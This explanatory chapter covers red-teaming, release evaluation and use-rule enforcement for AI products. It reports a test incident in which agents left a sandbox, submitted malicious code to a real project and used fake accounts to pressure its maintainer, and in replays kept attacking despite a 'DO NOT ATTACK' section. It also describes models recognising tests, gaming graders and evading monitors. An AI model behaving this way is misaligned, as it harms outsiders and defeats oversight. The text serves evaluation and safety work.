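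Testers recruited from the public bring variety, but companies tend to give them little time. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues compared, they spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two of the expert-led exercises lasted six or seven months. A short session may miss harms that take skill or patience to produce. The company also has to invite these testers explicitly, because its terms may forbid the public to test the product.

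Automated tools can try thousands of variations of an attack and repeat each one to see how often it works. Microsoft built a free tool for this, PyRIT, and found that it let testers cover many more risks than they could by hand. People still had to choose which harms to test for and judge the ambiguous responses. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple attacks often worked as well as mathematically optimised ones, and real attackers prefer simple attacks because they need few resources.

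The team also needs people who know the languages and cultures of the product's customers. Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Dutch and Spanish, and found that safety training given only in English carried over surprisingly well. That is encouraging for widely used languages, but it is little evidence of how the models would behave in Welsh or Somali. Testers may spend weeks reading disturbing material, so Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend letting them step away when they need to and giving them mental health support.

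### Keeping the test away from other people

Testers need written rules on which accounts and systems they may use, when to stop and whom to call. For the household assistant, the company would set up invented customers, a copy of the email service and a fake bank, and block the assistant from reaching anything else. A test in July 2026 shows what can happen without that block.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was measuring how well AI agents could find protected data on a simulated computer network. This tested the models' hacking skills, unlike a red-team test of a consumer product, but a test of an agent can involve the same risks. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards to see what the models could do, and had given them internet access so they could download tools.

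According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, agents went beyond the test in ten of 122 runs and took 19 actions on the live internet, some of them aimed at real people. Nine of these runs involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and one involved GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of harm, but admitted that in several cases only people's vigilance had prevented it.

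The activity began on 25 July. Nobody was watching the agents as they worked, and AISI discovered the activity on 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual outgoing traffic. Staff then stopped every run within about an hour.

In some runs, AISI had set up the task wrongly, which led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going outside the test. But agents also went outside the test in some runs where they had the right instructions. AISI hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone, because it thought models trained to behave well didn't need to be told.

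Such an instruction would probably have helped, but not enough. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in simulation for AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model continued its task from a summary of earlier work, to which they added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With about four of these, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked separately, that an attack would harm someone real. Even with all 16, it attacked in every replay. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three replays out of 25. An instruction from the user might work better than one in a summary, but a failure rate close to 12% is far too high when the target is someone with no part in the test.

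The company also has to check that its barriers work. Anthropic found four other incidents, all in tests built by one outside partner. The instructions in those tests described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left Claude connected. Trying to reach an outside website from the test system would take a minute and could reveal such an error.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. By 1 October it was ready to resume most of its testing, with live monitoring, redesigned tests and tighter limits on internet access, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). OpenAI has since moved the training and testing of its most advanced models to offline environments, and had its own models try to break out of them (OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*).

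The safest option is to simulate the outside world completely. AISI did this in September, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, in a test described in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). A language model supplied the responses of every website and person, so nobody could get hurt. GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders more often than two earlier OpenAI models had.

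A drawback of simulation is that the model may realise nothing is real. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays for this reason. They also found that models generally don't attack when they suspect their behaviour is being tested, so good behaviour in a simulation is weak evidence of good behaviour with customers. Bad behaviour deserves attention even if the model has remarked that the setting looks fake, since Mythos 5 wrongly described real people as simulated too.

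### Recording, grading and fixing failures

A useful record lets someone else repeat the failure. It includes the product version and settings, the whole conversation, every action the assistant took, the resulting harm, and how many attempts were made and how many produced the failure. The count is necessary because a model can respond differently to the same request. If the record says only "the assistant paid a fake invoice", engineers can't tell whether this happens rarely or half the time. "It paid in three attempts out of 20" gives them a rate to compare with results after the fix. Deciding how many attempts are enough is part of measurement, which comes after the search for failures.

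Testers also have to grade how serious each failure is. Anthropic used a scale from 0 to 10 when it reviewed real Claude Code sessions. Overwriting a scratch file that the user could restore scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

A consumer product needs different examples. The household assistant's scale should measure harm by its effect on the person, because losing 900 pounds is trivial for a large company but could leave a tenant unable to pay her rent. Two testers should grade each failure independently. If they often disagree, for example about whether an insensitive reply to a grieving user counts as harm, the policy probably needs a clearer rule.

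At Microsoft, the red team finds problems and the product teams fix them. For a fake invoice, having the payment system reject any payee the user hasn't confirmed would be more dependable than retraining the model. Because a fix can cause new failures, Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend several rounds of testing and repair, as Microsoft did with its Phi-3 models. They don't expect the work ever to be complete. The realistic aim is to make an attack cost more than the attacker could gain from it.

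### Apollo's test of the approval checker

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, ran one full round of red-team testing for Anthropic in a two-week pilot. It tested auto mode's checker, the AI model that decides whether Claude Code may take an action.

Apollo inserted dangerous actions into records of real coding sessions to see whether the checker would block them. The actions ranged from minor to severe and included leaks of private data. Apollo also used existing tests and a more adaptive form of attack, according to Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026). Apollo then gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had got through, with advice on how to stop them.

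Anthropic strengthened the checker, mainly by giving it more information about what it was protecting. For example, Anthropic now told the checker whether a code repository was public, which determines whether sending code there is routine or a leak. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

The checker caught about half of the unseen attacks it had previously missed, but it also missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks together, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

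Suppose the unseen set had 1,000 attacks and the old checker missed 12% of them, or 120. The new one would catch 60 of those but miss 2% of the 880 that the old one had caught, or about 18. These new misses would cancel almost a third of the gain, leaving about 78 misses in total. A company that retested only its old failures would see the 60 improvements but none of the 18 new mistakes.

The unseen attacks also test whether the checker merely learned to recognise the attacks Apollo had shared, without getting better at stopping others. The improvement on unseen attacks is good evidence that it learned more than that. The evidence would be more precise if Anthropic had published the miss rate for those attacks alone, since the fall from 12% to 7% includes the ones it had worked on. The unseen attacks also came from the same firm and the same short project as the shared ones, so they show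 less about attackers who think differently from Apollo.

Apollo designed its attacks to find the checker's weak points, and Anthropic describes them as more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The 7% figure is therefore also not the share of dangerous actions that gets through in ordinary use. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues more generally that test results support statistical predictions only about tasks drawn from the same set as the test tasks.

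The checker missed 17% of the real cases of overreach in Anthropic's earlier test, so its miss rate in ordinary use isn't necessarily lower than in a red-team test. Harm to customers also depends on how often the agent tries something dangerous. If it did so once in 10,000 actions and the checker missed 7% of those attempts, seven dangerous actions would get through per million.

Anthropic didn't report how many attacks Apollo used, so readers can't judge how precise the rates are. Anthropic also didn't report whether the stronger checker stopped more harmless actions. If it did, that could explain some of the improvement. Apollo's own account contains no rates.

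Apollo plans to repeat such tests when a company releases a new checker or when models become riskier. This is sensible because companies can update a checker without releasing a new model.

### The "security theater" critique

Feffer and colleagues argue that, because "red-teaming" has no settled meaning, presenting it as a cure for every AI risk comes close to security theater, a measure that makes people feel safer without doing much to protect them. They compared six exercises that all went by that name: one each on Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4 and DeepMind's Gopher, two on Anthropic's Claude models, and a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON. Some testers looked for threats to national security and others for anything "harmful", and they might have an hour or half a year to do it.

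The organisers also varied widely in how much they disclosed. They published examples of the failures from only three of the six exercises, and the full set of 38,961 attacks from only one. They didn't give the full cost of any exercise. The companies often described their fixes so vaguely that outsiders couldn't tell whether they had worked.

All six exercises found problems, and none led to a decision to withhold the model. This is limited evidence of how often testing stops a release, because Feffer and colleagues found their cases by searching for public reports, and a company that abandons a product after a bad test has little reason to publish one. Fixing a problem and then releasing the product can also be the right decision. The stronger criticism is that the fixes were described too vaguely for anyone to judge whether release was the right decision in these cases.

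Feffer and colleagues don't dismiss red-team testing, which in every case revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They object to a company saying "we red-teamed it" and expecting that to satisfy the public.

Some companies have since become more specific. Microsoft has published its method and five case studies. It also reports that its pre-release reviews and red-team work in 2024 included every flagship model added to its Azure OpenAI service and every Phi model, which someone could check. Anthropic named the testers for its two outside tests of auto mode, described the attacks they held back and published some unflattering results.

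The response to the July incident was also unusually open. AISI disclosed its mistakes within about a week, and Anthropic published a separate analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI is sharing the records with METR, an independent evaluation organisation, for further review.

But companies still choose what to disclose. Anthropic paid for the Trajectory Labs test, which found no successful attacks, and published this favorable result in its announcement of the feature being tested. If the results had been poor, customers might never have heard about them. A company can address this suspicion by committing, before it knows the results, to publish them.

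### What a published commitment should state

"We red-team our products before release" commits a company to almost nothing, because an afternoon's testing by two employees would satisfy it. Feffer and colleagues recommend that every report give at least the resources used, whether the test met goals set in advance, what the company did about the findings, and what other evaluations it ran. A promise made before the test should cover the same ground. For the household assistant, it might read:

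> Before we release the assistant, or let it take a new kind of action, our own red team and a named outside firm each spend at least 200 hours testing the version we intend to release. The outside firm tests it both as customers will receive it and with our filters switched off. No test uses real customers' accounts or can reach people outside the test. We fix every failure graded severe, and the outside firm then tests the fixes with attacks we have not seen. On the day of release, we publish the version tested, the cost, the harms we tested for and those we did not, and how many attacks succeeded before and after the fixes. We may withhold details that would help someone repeat an attack. The outside firm may publish its own account of the testing without our approval. If a test affects anyone outside the test, we tell them and report it publicly.

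The figure of 200 hours is a placeholder, but hours measure effort better than weeks because a three-week test could involve one person or thirty. Testing with the filters off shows what would happen if an attacker got past them. The list of untested harms may be the most useful part for customers. For example, a parent who reads that nobody tested how the assistant talks to children can decide not to let her children use it.

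The clause still lets the company decide which failures are severe, so the company should publish its grading scale before the test begins. The clause also doesn't cover changes after release. A company that updates its product every week can't spend 400 hours testing each version, so it would need to specify which changes require a full test and which require only a repeat of the old attacks.

Publishing the number of successful attacks gives companies a reason to hire weaker testers. A company with excellent testers will find more failures than one with poor testers, and a careless newspaper may take this to mean that its product is less safe. The figures after the fixes also depend on the testers' skill, because weak testers will fail to break the repaired product too. Readers should therefore compare the testers' hours, access and independence at two companies before comparing the results.

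## Measuring the product against the policy and deciding on release

A red-team test shows that a product can break its maker's rules. Before release, the company also needs to know how often the product breaks them and whether the latest fix helped. It measures this with evaluations based on its policy and the failures its testers found, and it reruns them on every new version.

### From a failure to a test

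Suppose the household assistant paid a fake invoice in three attempts out of 20. If engineers retested only that invoice after a fix, they wouldn't learn whether the assistant would still pay other fake invoices. A useful evaluation has a few hundred variants that differ in sender, amount, language and how closely the payee's name resembles one the user trusts. Each variant specifies the state of the account, the message that arrives and what counts as a failure, which here is any payment to a payee the user hasn't confirmed.

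The evaluation also needs genuine invoices that the assistant should pay. Otherwise, an assistant that never paid anyone would get a perfect score, even though it would leave its user's real bills unpaid.

Writing the test cases often exposes gaps in the policy. If the rule is that the assistant "asks before it pays", the test writer has to know whether a standing instruction to pay the water bill every month counts as asking. That question is easier to settle while writing the tests than after a customer complains.

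OpenAI built an evaluation from an incident in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the evaluation measures whether a model goes beyond its intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its product safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

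GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on one set of scenarios may not carry over to another. In AISI's simulations of similar behaviour, it did worse than two earlier OpenAI models. On 9 September, six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

### Checking the grader

Testers then grade each response. Where a failure leaves a trace, ordinary software is the best grader because it can check, for example, whether a fake bank recorded a payment. It is harder to judge whether a reply to a distressed user was harmful, and companies often use another AI model for this. OpenAI did so for many of the policy tests in its July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent.

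When unsafe responses are rare, a grader's false alarms can outnumber the unsafe responses it catches. Suppose 0.5% of an assistant's responses are unsafe, and the grader flags 90% of the unsafe responses and 2% of the safe ones. It will flag about 2.4% of all responses, nearly five times the true rate. If the share of unsafe responses doubled to 1%, the flagged share would rise only to 2.9%, so the company could easily overlook the change.

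To find the grader's miss rate and false alarm rate, the company can have two people who know the subject grade a sample without seeing the grader's grades. Overall agreement is a poor measure. If people consider 95% of responses safe, a grader that passes everything will match their grades 95% of the time. The sample should therefore include plenty of responses that people consider unsafe.

The company should repeat this check when it changes the model, because a better model can expose faults in the answer key. ChatGPT agent scored 91.4% on a set of short factual questions, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model with web browsing scored 95.4%. OpenAI investigated the difference and found cases where the agent's more thorough research had revealed possible flaws in the grading, such as Wikipedia articles that might be wrong.

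### What "no failures found" means

The company should set a maximum failure rate for each harm before anyone sees the test results. Otherwise a team that has worked on the product for a year may well decide that a 2% failure rate is acceptable just because the test showed 2%.

A pass mark of "no failures" is stricter the more tries the test includes. If the assistant fails in a share *p* of cases, the probability of seeing no failure in *n* independent tries is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* unless *n* is very small. If the true rate were higher than that, the test would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. If the test produces no failures, the company can therefore treat 3/*n* as an upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence.

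| Independent tries, no failures | The true failure rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

OpenAI tested by hand whether ChatGPT agent would refuse to make high-stakes decisions about things like housing, jobs or credit on the basis of highly sensitive personal data. The agent passed all ten tests, as well as all eight tests of whether it would avoid sharing sensitive data by mistake. The true failure rates could still be as high as 26% and 31%, respectively. Tests this small can't show that a safeguard is reliable, though they can catch one that is missing altogether.

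Many users can be harmed even when the permitted failure rate is low. If a million users each receive one fake invoice a month, a failure rate of 0.1% means 1,000 wrong payments a month.

The 3/*n* rule works only when there are no failures. To support a failure-rate ceiling of 1%, a company needs about 300 tries with no failures, 475 with one, or 630 with two. It should choose the number of tries in advance, because adding tries until the figures look good makes a passing result more likely even when the true failure rate is above the ceiling.

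### The Trajectory Labs figures

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test three Claude models against prompt injection. Each model faced 720 attempts, ten for each of 72 scenarios, and none succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the attack success rate for each model is about 3/720, or 0.4%.

The runs probably weren't independent. If 3% of the scenarios an attacker could devise always worked and the rest never did, a random set of 72 would contain no working scenario about 11% of the time, and running each one ten times wouldn't change that. In this extreme case, the test amounts to 72 tries and the ceiling is about 4%.

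The ten repeats of 72 scenarios are probably equivalent to somewhere between 72 and 720 independent tries. Statisticians describe how alike the repeats are with a correlation, *r*, which is 0 when they are independent and 1 when they always agree. The equivalent number of independent tries is roughly 720 / (1 + 9*r*). With a correlation of 0.5, that is about 131 tries, which gives a ceiling of 2.3%.

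The 5.83% success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol is 42 of the 720 attempts. Since 42 isn't a multiple of ten, at least one scenario must have worked on some attempts and failed on others, so the repeats added some information. But the successes could have come from as few as five scenarios or as many as 42. If all the attempts were independent, the true rate is plausibly between 4% and 8%. If the test was equivalent to only 72 independent attempts, the range is about 2% to 14%. Publishing the number of scenarios that succeeded at least once would narrow this down without further testing.

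The test also gives little evidence about auto mode itself, though it gives better evidence that the Claude models resist these attacks on their own. Anthropic reports that an average of 0.09% of attacks succeeded against its latest models with the permission checks bypassed and no additional safeguards. If that average covers the same three models, two of 2,160 attempts succeeded, and a fall from two to none could easily be luck. The automated reviewer in Codex made a visible difference because 19.03% of attacks succeeded without it.

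Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so every model in the comparison faced attacks that nobody had adapted to it. A criminal who targets the current version could keep adjusting an attack until it works.

### Testing the version customers get

Running the same evaluation on the bare model and on the finished product shows how much the product depends on its filters. If the assistant fails 10% of the time without them and 0.1% with them, nearly all of its protection comes from the filters.

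Age settings also need testing, with separate results for adult, teenage and signed-out accounts. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model applies age-appropriate limits for users under 18 more consistently than GPT-5.6 Sol. Those limits help only if the product identifies those users correctly. Suppose a chatbot's replies to romantic messages are unsuitable for teenagers 1% of the time in its teenage mode and 20% of the time in its adult mode. If the product mistakes one teenager in ten for an adult, teenagers will get unsuitable replies to 2.9% of their romantic messages, almost three times the rate found by testing the teenage mode alone.

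### What the ChatGPT agent card reports and omits

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent card is a useful example because it covers a consumer product and has separate tests for many policy rules. On OpenAI's standard test of requests that its policies forbid, the agent scored 100% in six of eight categories. OpenAI considered that test too easy to still be informative, so it added a harder one with longer conversations that resemble real use. On the harder test, the agent avoided unsafe replies 85.4% of the time on sexual content about minors and 80.3% on threatening harassment. These conversations are deliberately difficult, so the results don't measure how often the agent fails in ordinary use, but a reader who saw only the standard scores would have missed these failures.

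The agent beat o3 in all 11 categories of the harder test, but did worse than its predecessor on some other tests. One used a prompt injection to try to make the agent fetch private information and send it to an attacker. The agent resisted 67% of the time, compared with 75% for a late version of Operator. OpenAI launched the agent with several other protections, including automated monitors, and switched off its memory so that attackers couldn't steal data from it. However, the 67% is for the model alone. OpenAI gives no matching figure for the whole product, so readers can't tell how many of the attacks that succeeded against the model would also have succeeded against the product.

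The tables of policy tests also leave out how many conversations each score is based on, how often the grader was wrong, and what score would have stopped the launch. They compare the agent only with the previous model, which can show whether it improved but not whether it was good enough.

OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra describes the model as safer than GPT-5.6 Sol and covers both unsafe replies and unnecessary refusals. The commentary *GPT-5.6 The System Card* criticizes OpenAI's system cards for omitting much of what Anthropic's include.

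### When the model recognises the test

All of this depends on a product behaving the same way in a test as it does with customers. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, makes that less certain. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, describes more signs of this ability than before, according to extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026). In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

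Suppose a model breaks a rule 5% of the time in real use and in tests it fails to detect, but never in tests it detects. If it detects 60% of tests, the company will measure a failure rate of 2%. If the next version detects 90%, the company will measure 0.5% and may announce a fourfold improvement, even though customers still face a 5% failure rate. Running more tests won't correct this, because even after 3,000 tests without a failure, the 0.1% upper limit on the failure rate applies only to situations the model treats like those tests.

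The company can compare the failure rate in cases where the model mentions a test with the rate in cases where it doesn't. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card describes a related habit, "verbalized metagaming", in which the model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded. Neither comparing failure rates nor looking for metagaming catches suspicions that the model never writes down. If customers have agreed to that use of their data, the company can also base test cases on real use, which makes them harder for the model to recognise than invented ones. Even so, a company that finds many signs of evaluation awareness should lower its confidence in a good score and plan to keep measuring after release.

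### Who signs off

Someone then has to decide whether the results are good enough. OpenAI and Anthropic have published procedures for making this decision, but only for the most severe risks.

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the safeguards. It can recommend approving a release, testing further or strengthening the safeguards, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees these decisions. When OpenAI published a separate document on legal requirements in May 2026, it confirmed that this framework was still the basis of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

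Anthropic gives the decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out its safety framework. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who advises | The Safety Advisory Group | In-house experts, who write a risk report, and colleagues who criticise it |
| Who decides | The company's leadership | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
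| What the board does | A committee oversees the decisions | Usually learns of the decision afterwards |
| Which harms count | New risks of severe harm | Catastrophic risks |

Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that chooses some of the directors, must both approve the risk report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are already dangerous. This extra check is sensible because a company in a hurry can easily use what others are doing as an excuse.

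Anthropic has also weakened an earlier promise. In the first version of its policy, it committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It now promises to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and can't make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Otherwise it would "strongly consider" pausing. Anthropic argues that if careful companies stop while others carry on, the least careful ones will set the pace.

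That argument may have merit for catastrophic risks, but it doesn't justify releasing a household assistant that pays fake invoices. The victims would be the company's own customers, and a competitor's bad product wouldn't make them safer.

Neither framework would settle whether to release the household assistant, because losing someone's rent money isn't a catastrophe as they define it. Microsoft's process comes closer, because its Sensitive Uses team reviews projects that could affect a person's legal position or life opportunities, injure them physically or psychologically, or threaten their human rights. This test depends on how the product affects people rather than how powerful the model is, so it could cover a tenant-screening app built on an old model.

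Staff who believe their company has ignored its own tests need a way to report it. Anthropic lets employees report possible breaches of its framework anonymously to more than one person, and at least one executive who receives these reports must not work under the Responsible Scaling Officer. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns. A company could extend the same protections to reports about ordinary consumer harms.

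### When a test fails just before the launch

Suppose the household assistant is due for release on Monday. In testing on Thursday, it misses signs that a user is suicidal in 14 of 400 conversations, more than the maximum of eight the company had set.

If a product fails a test, the team should rerun the test only after a fix, with new cases, and keep both sets of results. Repeating the test on an unchanged product gives it more chances to pass by luck. If passing requires 100 tries without a failure, a product that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of passing a single run and a 75% chance of passing at least one of three.

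If the payments feature had failed, the assistant could launch without it. Removing a feature wouldn't fix a failure in how the assistant responds to distress, because people will tell any chatbot that they are in distress. Releasing the product to fewer people would reduce the number harmed but not the risk to each user. That leaves fixing the problem or postponing the launch. If the policy allows a waiver, the person who signs it shouldn't be the one who promised the launch date.

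Companies sometimes postpone releases. In July 2025, a week before it planned to release a downloadable model, OpenAI delayed the release to do more safety testing. Its research lead Aidan Clark explained that "this one can't be deprecated" (The Decoder, 2025). A company can withdraw or repair a chatbot that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that people have downloaded. This is a good reason to set stricter pass marks for downloadable models.

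The next two cases concerned security. In June 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 at first only to a small group of government-approved partners. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) called this the first such request before a launch. OpenAI complied, according to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), although it had planned to make the models widely available within weeks.

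In August, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because of the model's hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) noted that this may have been the first time a leading AI company publicly slowed a model for that reason. OpenAI published the system card 27 days after the first report. The delay shows that a launch date can move when the danger is to national security or computer networks, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI would hold back a chatbot for handling distressed users badly.

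Deadlines can also make the tests worse. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of evaluations three days later than its policy required, and said the extra time had improved them. Some of its evaluations had also lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, which can make a dangerous ability look weaker than it is. Anthropic then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work. More time should improve each round, but it also meant a new problem could go unnoticed for twice as long.

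### Robinson's resignation from OpenAI

David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in the autumn of 2026 after three and a half years at the company. In an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants and busy airports, where backup systems stop one person's mistake from becoming a disaster (*OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, The News International, 2026). He also called OpenAI's culture "broken" in an interview for *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026).

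OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). The Astra delay two months earlier supports the claim that it slows down when needed, but doesn't address Robinson's main complaint, about the ordinary pace of work between such emergencies.

Robinson saw the reports behind a dozen launches, so his view deserves weight. Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team on controlling future AI, made a similar complaint when he left in May 2024. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", a remark later quoted in The Next Web. Two senior people who left more than two years apart are unlikely to have shared a purely personal grievance. But neither quotation identifies a product that OpenAI released after it failed a test, and outsiders would need such an example to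 judge whether the company had broken its own rules.

In July 2026, OpenAI merged its safety work into its research department. Mark Chen, a senior executive, told staff that this would give safety an "earlier and more direct role" in launch decisions. Earlier involvement helps because a fault is easier to fix during design than just before launch. But the merger could leave safety staff reporting to the people whose models they are supposed to hold back.

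OpenAI could answer much of this criticism by publishing, for each launch, the pass marks it set beforehand, the first result of every test, any reruns and the name of whoever approved an exception. That record would show whether the company slows down when a test fails.

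## Enforcing the use rules after release

Tests before release can't show what millions of customers will do with a product. Once it is on sale, the company has to find the people who break its usage policy, stop them, and correct mistaken accusations. Companies do most of this with software, because no company could employ enough people to read every conversation.

### From a blocked reply to a closed account

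If a man asks a chatbot to write threats to his former partner, a filter may immediately block his request or the chatbot's reply. A crime writer might trigger the same filter, and Anthropic states in its usage policy that running into a block doesn't by itself mean that someone has broken the rules.

If the man keeps trying, automated systems may flag his account, and an investigator may review his requests. The company then decides how to respond.

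| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it finds violations | Detection and monitoring by its Safeguards Team | Automated systems and human review | Automated and manual monitoring |
| What it may do | Warn the user; throttle, limit, suspend or end access | Notify the user; restrict its AI products or the whole Google account after repeated violations | End access or impose "other penalties" |
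| How to appeal | A form that the user reaches by logging in to the banned account | A link in the restriction notice | An appeal to OpenAI |

Throttling means slowing a customer's use, which limits the damage while the company investigates. Google's sanctions can have the widest effects, because a Google account may also hold someone's email and photographs. Restricting that account by mistake could do far more harm than cutting off access to a chatbot.

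Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* explains that warnings to API customers depend on the amount of violating use across the whole account. A few abusive landlords could therefore trigger a warning to the tenant-screening firm, so the firm needs its own way to find and remove them.

Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXSI also report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearing house. Anthropic made 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. Hash matching can't recognise new images, including those an AI has just made. A separate classifier looks for new material and produced 2,018 reports.

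### What Anthropic's ban figures show

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million reported for the previous six months. Harmful use didn't necessarily grow eightfold, because the total includes accounts banned for breaking the terms of service or signing up from an unsupported country, and one spammer with a script can open thousands of accounts. The figure would be much more useful if Anthropic broke it down by reason.

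Banned users filed 398,000 appeals in the same half-year, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, equal to about 11% of appeals. In the second half of 2024, the share was about 4%, with 1,500 bans overturned and 36,000 appeals, according to Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025). Anthropic may be banning more people by mistake or may have become more willing to admit mistakes.

Appeals equaled only about 3.5% of bans, so these figures are weak evidence about the bans that nobody appealed. If 11% of all bans were wrong, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts. The real number is probably lower, because people with a good case have more reason to appeal. Anthropic could estimate it by having staff re-examine a random sample of the unappealed bans.

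Google's enforcement page and OpenAI's usage policies describe monitoring and appeals but give no totals for either.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose people have 1 billion conversations with a chatbot in a month, and one in 10,000 breaks a rule. A detector catches 95% of the violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless conversations. These numbers are invented, but a company would be pleased with a detector this accurate.

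| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks a rule | 95,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 998,900,100 | 999,900,000 |
| Total | 1,094,900 | 998,905,100 | 1,000,000,000 |

The detector flags about 1.1 million conversations, and fewer than 9% of them are real violations. It very rarely flags a harmless conversation, but harmless conversations outnumber violations by almost 10,000 to one.

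Reading all the flagged conversations at two minutes each would take about 36,500 hours. The company would need around 300 investigators working 20 six-hour days a month, and they would spend over 90% of their time on people who had done nothing wrong. They would probably also get into the habit of clicking "harmless", as users of AI agents do with "Allow".

The company could save this expense by banning every flagged account automatically. If each conversation came from a different account, the company would ban almost a million innocent people. If 3.5% of them appealed and every appeal succeeded, about 965,000 would still be banned.

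Adding a second, slower check before an investigator sees the case works much better. If this check keeps 90% of the real violations and only 1% of the false alarms, investigators receive about 95,500 cases, nearly 90% of them real. Twenty-seven people could read them all. However, the company misses 14,500 violations instead of 5,000. The second check also has to make different mistakes from the first, and a similar model might wrongly flag the same crime novel.

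Another option is to act only after several flags. This protects most people who trigger the detector by chance, but not a crime writer whose work triggers it every week. A fixed threshold can also be unfair to large operators. At a 0.1% false alarm rate, an app with a million harmless conversations a month would collect 1,000 false flags, so thresholds for operators should be a share of their traffic.

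The problem gets worse as violations get rarer. If only one conversation in a million broke the rule, about a million conversations would be flagged by the same detector, and only 950 of them would be violations. For the rarest and most serious harms, a company needs a method with far fewer false alarms, which is one reason to use hash matching.

When a false alarm reaches an investigator, a stranger reads a private conversation, perhaps about an illness or a failing marriage. OpenAI promises "privacy safeguards" and "clear review processes" in its usage policies but doesn't describe them there. Its *Business terms* have also allowed it to use business customers' content to enforce its policies. A company can hide names, show investigators only the flagged passage and record who opened it. But an investigator who sees only one passage may mistake a scene from a novel for a real threat, so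 investigators should be able to request more of the conversation.

### From registering applications to monitoring use

In late 2022, OpenAI switched from vetting operators' applications to monitoring their use, which changed the kinds of violations it could find. It stopped requiring registration on 9 November, three weeks before it launched ChatGPT. In a notice quoted in the developer forum thread *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, it predicted that monitoring would prevent misuse more effectively "while reducing up-front friction for developers".

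Registration can reveal what an app is for before it harms anyone. The tenant-screening firm would have had to describe its product, and OpenAI could have asked who would check the rankings. But a firm can lie on the form or change its app after registering, and even an honest firm can't predict everything its users will ask.

Monitoring shows how people use a product, including those who abuse a legitimate app. It doesn't show why someone asked a question or what they did with the answer. Unless a filter blocks the reply, monitoring detects a violation only after it has happened.

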